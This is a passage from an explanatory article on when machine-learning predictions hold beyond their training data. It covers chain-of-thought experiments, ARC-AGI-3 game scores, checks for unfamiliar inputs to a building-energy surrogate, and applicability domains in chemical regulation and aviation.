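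Every chain was correct on pairs of operations from the training data. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible pairs (replace–replace, replace–move and move–replace) and tested them on move–move, another out-of-combination case. The intermediate steps were always right, but only 0.01% of the answers were. In training, a replacement always followed an initial move, so a model could answer those problems correctly without using the second instruction.

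By contrast, models trained only on replace–move and tested on move–replace got every answer right and every intermediate step wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, and the models apparently wrote the steps for the order they were trained on. When a test included an operation that was absent from training, no chain was correct, but no learner could know what an instruction means without ever seeing it carried out.

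The failures were easy to repair. Generally, the models quickly picked up a missing transformation when it made up just 0.015% of the data in further training. Zhao and colleagues also tested language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and they report that performance depended on the distance from the training data at every size. They conclude that chains of thought reproduce patterns from training and become fragile beyond it. They support this with a bound on the expected loss in use:

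$$R_{\text{use}}\;\le\;\hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The distance $\Delta$ ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Once $\Delta$ reaches one half, the middle term alone equals $B$, so the bound allows any loss. The bound is therefore consistent with failure far from the training data but doesn't imply it. In the Kepler experiment, the training and test orbits did not overlap, so $\Delta$ was 1, yet linear regression on the logarithms was off by only 3.8%.

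An experiment on sequence length also supports the view that training only widens the range. Aguilar and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label each position in a sequence according to a repeating pattern. With learned codes for the positions, the networks made no errors on the four repetitions used in training, but they were wrong about 98–99% of the time on later positions, hardly better than guessing. With codes that gave each position's place within the pattern, the error rate was at most 0.2%.

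Both experiments used narrow training data, which limits what we can conclude from them about models trained on much of the internet. Xu and colleagues had found that graph networks needed varied training graphs to learn a rule that extends to new ones, and three pairs of operations provide very little variety. Shortcuts like the one in the move–move test are less useful to a model that has seen thousands of procedures in which almost any step can follow any other.

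### Games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3 tests the largest models in situations designed to be unfamiliar. The models play small games on a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours, and nobody tells them the rules or the goal. The games rely on basic notions such as objects, gravity, and inside and outside, but avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. To check that the games differed from each other, the designers counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

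The score depends on how many actions the player needs. It is 100% if the player completes every level at least as efficiently as people playing the game for the first time. In March 2026, all frontier models scored below 1%. By July, the best model had scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The table shows several later results.

| Model | Release, 2026 | Standard setup | Highest score in any setup |
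|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the three newer models come from Faisal, and the highest scores for the two November models come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With an adapter for the provider's own software, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories.

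An AI model can now adapt highly efficiently to games like those in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and that it needed about half as many on average. In the spring, *ARC-AGI-3* had argued that such efficient adaptation was still well out of reach, and that the reasoning of AI models was tied to the knowledge in their training data.

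Developers may have trained their newer models on large numbers of invented games, as the foundation suspects they did with the earlier puzzles. Because the training data is undisclosed, nobody outside the companies can rule this out. But such training can't explain large differences between runs of the same model, such as GPT-6 Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% when the setup changed. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes much of an earlier model's difficulty to a test setup that discarded its reasoning and cut off the older part of its history.

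Telling models how to proceed made an even larger difference. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and use it to plan their moves. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. They could also study the public games while developing the method. Still, the model's weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from how it used its observations.

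Increasing reasoning effort alone helped less than adding the adapter. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. In the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and its score was lower with low reasoning effort than with none.

When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write code, the model built tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding paths, then added programs for fighting and for the guards' movements, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. This resembles the second view of pretraining, since the same procedure of guessing, testing and revising rules worked in games with different rules.

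Part of the success also comes from new data. Every move gives the model an observation from the game itself, so its training data don't have to cover that game. The range condition still applies to the rules the model infers. A program can reproduce every past move and still be wrong about a situation that hasn't come up yet, just as $T_9$ matched the sine only inside the window. In these games, such a mistake usually wastes a few moves and supplies the missing observation.

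The energy surrogate cannot do this. For a wall with a U-value of 0.10, it only returns one number. A language model with access to EnergyPlus could simulate several buildings with such walls and compare its estimate with the results. Its final answer would then depend on the simulation, and much less on whether pretraining had covered similar walls.

### Search with a reliable check

Mathematics has stricter checks than games do, because a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Faisal, ARC Prize cites this proof and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude as examples of how AI can work through open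 problems once they are stated formally.

A model that is usually wrong can still be useful if its answers can be checked. Suppose a model's attempts at a proof are correct 1% of the time, independently of each other. The probability that at least one of 500 attempts is correct is $1-0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%, and a proof checker can identify the correct proof. More attempts don't help if the model never produces the right idea. Broad training data and step-by-step reasoning therefore help the model find candidates, while the check makes the accepted answer reliable.

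A proof checker can't show how far the ideas in a proof went beyond the training data, and only the companies that trained the models can inspect those data.

Many practical questions have no exact way to check an answer. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed, predictable rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate a field only if the base model knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. One possible reason is that no program can decide whether a piece of research is good enough.

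Engineering problems often fall between these extremes. A simulation can test a predicted heating demand within minutes, but the test is only as accurate as the simulation's model of the building. Nobody can test today how much heat the building will need in thirty years, after its insulation has aged and its occupants have changed.

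## Checking both conditions before relying on a prediction

Even when nobody can check a prediction directly, an engineer can check whether the new case meets the structure and range conditions. It makes sense to begin with the checks that take the least work:

1. Compare the definitions, units and parts of the new case with those in the training data.
2. Check the range of each input, then the combinations.
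3. Measure how far the new case is from the training cases, or how densely they surround it.
4. Test the model on whole groups of cases that it did not have in training.
5. Accept the prediction, collect more data, or run the simulation.

The numbers in this example are invented. An owner plans to insulate the walls of an older office block but keep its windows, and the architect wants to know how much heat the block will then need each year. The available surrogate has five inputs and was trained on 300 simulated offices.

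| Input | Training range | Mean | Standard deviation | Renovated block | Standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area (m²) | 500–3,200 | 1,700 | 600 | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Storeys | 2–6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Share of glass in the façade | 10–50% | 30% | 8% | 26% | −0.5 |
| Wall U-value | 0.14–0.26 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.155 | −1.5 |
| Window U-value | 0.65–1.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.5 |

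Offices with better walls usually have better windows too, so the two U-values have a correlation of 0.9. The other inputs are uncorrelated.

### Definitions, units and parts

The architect's drawings give a floor area of 1,845 m², measured between the inner surfaces of the outer walls. The training data use outside dimensions, which give 2,000 m² for the same building. A range check would miss this mismatch. Some unit errors are easier to catch. For example, a window's U-value of 1.0 becomes about 0.18 in American units, far below the U-value of any window in the data.

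The engineer then compares the block's parts with those of the training buildings. The block is also a plain box with a flat roof. If it had an atrium or a stepped roof, the surrogate would have no input for that feature, and the engineer could use a simulation or a component-based model instead.

The comparison should also cover conditions that the inputs leave out. Suppose all the training offices close at night, but the new tenant is a call centre that never closes. The surrogate would receive the same five numbers as it would if the tenant closed at night, and return the same prediction. No calculation on those numbers can reveal the problem, so someone who knows the building has to identify it.

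### Leverage

All five values are inside their ranges, but the combination of good walls and poor windows is unusual. Leverage, a quantity from linear regression, can detect this. Let $X$ be the table of training inputs, with one row per building and an extra column of ones, and let $x$ be the row for the new building. Then

$$h(x)=x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x$$

If the noise in the outputs has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the regression's prediction at $x$ is $\sigma^2h(x)$, so the data constrain the prediction poorly where the leverage $h(x)$ is high. The average leverage over the training data is $p/n$, where $p$ is the number of columns and $n$ the number of rows. Here that is 6/300, or 0.02. A common rule is to flag any point with leverage above three times the average.

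With these correlations, the formula becomes

$$h=\frac1n+\frac1{n-1}\left(\frac{z_4^2-2\rho z_4z_5+z_5^2}{1-\rho^2}+z_1^2+z_2^2+z_3^2\right)$$

where the $z$ values are the entries in the last column of the table, from top to bottom, and $\rho$ is 0.9. The two U-values contribute 45 to the bracket and the other three inputs together contribute 1.5, so the leverage is 0.16, eight times the average. If the windows were as good as the walls, both would be 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the leverage would be only 0.016.

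Leverage measures distance from the centre of the data, adjusted for correlation, so it misses gaps near the centre. If the data contained no offices with wall U-values between 0.18 and 0.22, a building at 0.20 would still have low leverage.

### Distance and density

The distance to the nearest training case does reveal such gaps:

$$d(x)=\min_i\sqrt{\sum_j\left(\frac{x_j-x_{ij}}{s_j}\right)^2}$$

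Here $x_{ij}$ is input $j$ of training building $i$, and $s_j$ is that input's standard deviation. Averaging the distance over several neighbours makes it less sensitive to a single odd training case. The renovated block's average distance to its five nearest neighbours is 2.0, while for 95% of the training buildings this average is 1.6 or less.

This formula gives a difference of one standard deviation the same weight for every input. A building can therefore look unfamiliar because of an input that hardly affects heating demand, or familiar despite a small difference in an input that affects it a lot.

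A density estimate counts all the training cases but gives nearby ones more weight:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{n\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\,b^{d}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is now the number of inputs and the inputs are again in standard deviations. The bandwidth $b$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and someone has to choose it. With $b=0.5$, a training building at a distance of 2 has a weight of 0.0003, compared with 0.61 for one at a distance of 0.5. With $b=1$, the weights are 0.14 and 0.88, so the same building looks much less isolated. Density estimates also become unreliable with many inputs, because nearly every region is then almost empty.

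### Disagreement within an ensemble

Distance and density depend only on the inputs. An ensemble also shows how much the prediction varies among models that fit the same data. With $M$ models and an average prediction of $\bar h$, the disagreement is

$$s(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(h_m(x)-\bar h(x)\big)^2}$$

Suppose five networks predict 52, 55, 49, 58 and 51 MWh for the renovated block. Their average is 53 MWh, with a standard deviation of 3.5 MWh, compared with a typical 0.8 MWh on held-out offices. This larger disagreement is another warning that the prediction may be unreliable. Low disagreement would have been only weak evidence that it was reliable, because networks trained on the same data can share the same error.

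*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty due to limited data from uncertainty due to natural variation, which more data cannot remove. An ensemble of models that each predict a single number measures only the first kind. The paper also notes that engineers have used Gaussian processes as surrogates since the early 2000s, but mainly use the uncertainty estimates to choose the next simulation. Engineers seldom use these estimates to detect unfamiliar cases, and seldom check their accuracy.

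### Distant cases that a formula can answer

Training data can sometimes determine the answer even at points far from them. Rocha and colleagues showed this in their experiment with $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, in which the training points were 1 to 2.2 from the centre and the test points were further out. The function repeats whenever $x^2+y^2$ increases by $2\pi$. At a distance of 2.7 from the centre, for example, $x^2+y^2$ is 7.29, which is $2\pi$ more than 1.007, so the function has the same value as at a distance of about 1, which is within the training range.

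Anyone who knows the formula can trace 56.3% of the test points back to the training range in this way. These points were on average further from the training data than the rest (1.16 compared with 0.82), and an ensemble of six networks disagreed more about them. Both measures therefore gave a stronger warning for the points whose values can be worked out from the training range with the formula.

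The warnings were still correct for the networks, which did about equally badly on both groups of points. Distance can indicate that a fitted model is unreliable, but not whether someone with the right formula could do better. The training data covered only 0.61 of a cycle, so they showed no repetition. The knowledge that the function repeats came from the sine the researchers had given their search program.

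### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate an interval with a guaranteed success rate. The engineer simulates $n$ further offices, called the calibration set, and records the size of the surrogate's error on each one. For an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, let $q$ be the error in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ when they are sorted from smallest to largest. The interval for a new building is $h(x)\pm q$, and

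$$P\big(h(x)-q\le y\le h(x)+q\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally probable, as it is when they are all random draws from the same distribution. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ errors, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$.

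With 99 calibration offices and a miss rate of 10%, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 2.1 MWh, the interval for the renovated block is 50.9 to 55.1 MWh. But the block is not a random draw from the distribution of the calibration offices, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The interval has the same width for every building, so its width can't be used to detect this problem. Reweighting the calibration errors can restore the guarantee under a known covariate shift, but only inside the support of the training data.

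Even for exchangeable cases, the guarantee holds only on average. If one office in ten has an unusual form, the intervals could contain the true value for every ordinary office, miss it for every unusual one, and still reach 90% coverage.

### Why random test splits flatter a model

The checks so far indicate that the renovated block is unusual, but not how large the surrogate's error will be. To estimate that error, the engineer needs to test the surrogate on cases that differ from the training data in a similar way, which a random split rarely provides.

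Suppose the 300 offices are ten variants of each of 30 designs. Each design has some unrecorded feature that typically shifts its demand by 5 MWh, and variants of the same design differ by about another 1 MWh. After a random split, a held-out variant has about nine other variants of its design in the training data. A flexible model can identify the design from its dimensions and predict the average demand of those variants, with a typical error of about 1 MWh. On a new design, the typical error is $\sqrt{5^2+1^2}$, or about 5.1 MWh. Holding out every variant of some designs would have revealed this larger error.

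The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on how the model will be used. If it has to work for new designs, hospitals or cities, the test set should contain only ones that are absent from the training data. If it has to work next year, the test data should come from a later period than the training data. If users will apply it beyond the range of the data, the test set should contain the cases at the edge of that range.

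*Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (Sugiura and Mizoguchi, 2026) applied several of these splits to 9,024 crystals with foreign atoms between their layers, built from 188 layered host structures. Two models predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. One is a graph network trained as a whole, and the other feeds the fixed outputs of three pretrained networks into a simple regression. The table gives root-mean-square errors in electronvolts (eV) per atom.

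| Test compounds | Graph network | Pretrained features and simple regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| Host structures missing from training | 0.120 | 0.099 |
| Energies outside the training range | 0.378 | 0.205 |

The graph network's error was twice as large on new hosts as on a random selection, and six times as large on extreme energies. Reporting R² alone would have hidden much of this increase. R² fell only from 0.993 on the random selection to 0.914 on the extreme energies, because the extreme energies varied so much.

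The researchers split the data by time, training on alloys from the 2018 release of a materials database and testing on alloys added by 2021. The error was 2.778 eV per atom for a graph network trained as a whole and 0.881 for their method. The highest energy was 1.6 eV per atom in the training data and 4.4 among the newer alloys, so the test also required predictions outside the training range.

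The result of a group split can depend heavily on which group is held out. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on yeast DNA to recognise stretches that encode proteins, then tested them on five other organisms. A network with a standard code for positions had an AUC of 0.745 on the original yeast. Its AUC was 0.823 on another species of yeast but 0.459, worse than chance, on the tuberculosis bacterium. The two yeasts have DNA of similar chemical composition, while the bacterium's is very different. Inputs based on the genetic code, which the organisms share, raised the AUC on the bacterium to 0.750. A researcher who had tested only on the second yeast would have concluded that the standard network transfers well.

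### Testing at the edge of the data

Data from just beyond the training window can distinguish functions that look almost identical inside it. Let $\varepsilon_V$ be the root-mean-square difference between two candidate functions over a strip beyond the edge. Aguilar and colleagues prove that the best test on $n_V$ points from the strip picks the right candidate with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n_V}\,\varepsilon_V}{2\sigma}\right)$$

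This has the same form as their bound for data inside the window, but the candidates often differ much more in the strip. Between $\pi$ and $\pi+1$, the sine and its degree-9 polynomial $T_9$ have a root-mean-square difference of about 0.06, compared with 0.0016 inside the window. With noise of 0.1, about 30 points from the strip are enough to identify the right candidate 95% of the time, compared with about 42,000 from the window.

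The strip must be wide enough for the candidates to separate. If their difference is at least $ru$ at distance $u$ from the edge, its root mean square over a strip of width $\delta$ is at least $r\delta/\sqrt3$. Over a strip of width $\sqrt3\,\varepsilon/r$, the root mean square difference is therefore at least as large as the $\varepsilon$ inside the window.

In the experiment described earlier, scoring at the edge selected the right family of functions in 100% of trials, compared with 81.3% for cross-validation. The results were similar at noise levels from 0.001 to 1.

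An engineer with no data beyond the training range can hold back the outermost cases for testing and train on the rest. This works only if there are enough outermost cases, and it can't distinguish candidate models that diverge only farther out. For instance, the degree-15 polynomial is still within 0.0001 of the sine at $\pi+1$.

To test the surrogate, the engineer holds out the 30 offices with the largest mismatch between wall and window quality and trains it on the other 270. The average error on these 30 is 9%, compared with 3% when a random tenth is held out instead. The renovated block has a larger mismatch than any of the 30, so the engineer should expect an error of at least 9% there.

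### Materials with a missing element

A held-out group can belong to a new category and still fall within the range of the training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, tested models on materials with an element, a row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal structure missing from the training data. The models did well on most tests because most of the test materials were in regions the training data covered well. Compounds of one metal, for example, can closely resemble those of its neighbours in the periodic table. The harder cases included compounds of hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine.

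In *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks*, Zhao and Li (2026) examined what a network relies on when an element is missing from its training data. They removed every compound containing one element, then predicted the formation energies of those compounds. One network received only the positions of the atoms, with no information about the elements. Another received the positions and a separate yes-or-no input for each element. The table gives average errors in eV per atom.

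| Missing element | Positions only | Separate input for each element |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Iodine | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Boron | 0.84 | 1.24 |
| Hydrogen | 2.64 | 2.76 |
| Oxygen | 0.92 | 2.83 |
| Fluorine | 1.05 | 2.83 |

For five of the six elements, the extra inputs made the predictions worse. When oxygen is missing from the training data, its input is zero in every training compound, so the data do not determine the weights on that input. The input for intermediate roof area in the building surrogate had the same problem. Describing each element by properties it shares with others, such as its place in the periodic table, makes a missing element more similar to those in the training data. For every element, at least one such description gave a much lower error than positions alone, but no single description was best for all six.

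Adding a few compounds of the missing element to the training data helped far more than a better description. When Zhao and Li added two such compounds, using one of the property-based descriptions, the errors for hydrogen and fluorine fell by more than 75%. With ten, the error was below 0.2 for all six elements, and the choice of description hardly mattered.

Retraining the network on ten hydrogen compounds reduced the error from 1.62 to 0.14. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the same ten compounds only to rescale and shift the existing predictions, which reduced the error to 0.59. Retraining therefore did more than correct a constant bias. The added compounds came from the same pool as the test compounds, so these results do not show how well the network would predict a very different kind of hydrogen compound.

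### Accepting, collecting data or simulating

The right approach to the renovated block depends on how accurate the answer has to be and how many similar cases will follow. If the architect only wants to know whether the renovation saves more than a third of the heat, and the surrogate predicts a saving of 60%, an error of 10 or 15% in the predicted demand would not change the conclusion. If the heating system has to be sized to within 5%, the prediction is not accurate enough.

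For a single building, the simplest solution is to simulate it. If the simulation gives 58 MWh, the surrogate's average prediction of 53 MWh was about 9% too low, and the conformal interval did not contain the simulated value. If the owner plans to renovate a hundred similar blocks, it makes more sense to simulate perhaps twenty with good walls and old windows, add half of them to the training data, and test the retrained surrogate on the other half. The engineer can then repeat the checks.

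### Declared domains in chemical regulation

In some fields, official rules require developers to declare in advance where their model is reliable, a region usually called the applicability domain. The term is best known from models that predict a chemical's toxicity or other properties from its molecular structure. The OECD (2004), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks for "a defined domain of applicability" in its principles for such models. It explains that each model is limited to certain types of structure, physical and chemical properties, and mechanisms of action.

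The first of the five principles requires a model to have a defined endpoint, meaning a clear statement of what it predicts, because laboratories can measure the same kind of toxicity with different procedures. This principle covers the meaning of the output, and the third covers the range of chemicals, so the principles address both conditions.

A valid model can still give unacceptable predictions for particular chemicals. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four checks for each prediction. The inputs must be correct, the substance must be within the applicability domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit its regulatory purpose. Assessors should normally disregard a prediction for a substance outside the domain. They may make an exception for a good reason, for instance if a laboratory test is technically impossible but the regulator still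 needs a number. For a substance near the domain's boundary, the decision depends on the reliability check, which includes the model's accuracy on similar substances.

If a model covers only certain classes of organic chemicals, assessors should disregard its predictions for other classes, even when every measured property is within the model's numerical ranges. The framework also warns about models that check for molecular fragments known to be toxic. If a substance contains a fragment the model has no data on, a prediction of "not toxic" may only reflect that lack of data.

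The framework does not prescribe how to draw the boundary, and notes that a narrower domain generally makes a model look more accurate. A developer can therefore improve the reported accuracy by excluding difficult chemicals, so users should check both the accuracy and the size of the domain. According to REACHonline's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*, the EU's chemicals law allows a model's result to replace a laboratory test only if the substance falls within the model's domain and other conditions are met.

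### The operational design domain in aviation

European aviation guidance uses a similar concept. In its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) distinguishes a whole system's operational domain, meaning the conditions in which it has to work, from the operational design domain of its machine-learning component. The operational design domain is more detailed and can include properties of the input data, such as the brightness, contrast and blur of camera images.

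Developers have to list the parameters of this domain and their ranges. EASA allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. For example, a landing camera might need a visibility of 1.5 kilometres by day but 5 kilometres at night. The domain can also exclude some of the conditions in which the whole system operates, if the component does not perform well enough in them.

Developers then collect training and test data to fit the declared domain, and show that the data are complete and representative. This reverses the usual order, in which someone trains a model on the available data and later works out where it is reliable. The component's requirements must also cover detecting out-of-distribution inputs during operation. Before training, experts review whether the list of parameters is correct and complete, and may notice a relevant variable that nobody has recorded.

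EASA initially planned to accept such components in aircraft only below the two highest levels of criticality. It has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation. Developers still largely decide how to choose the parameters. Werner (2026) finds in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a system's operation into a domain for its machine-learning component.
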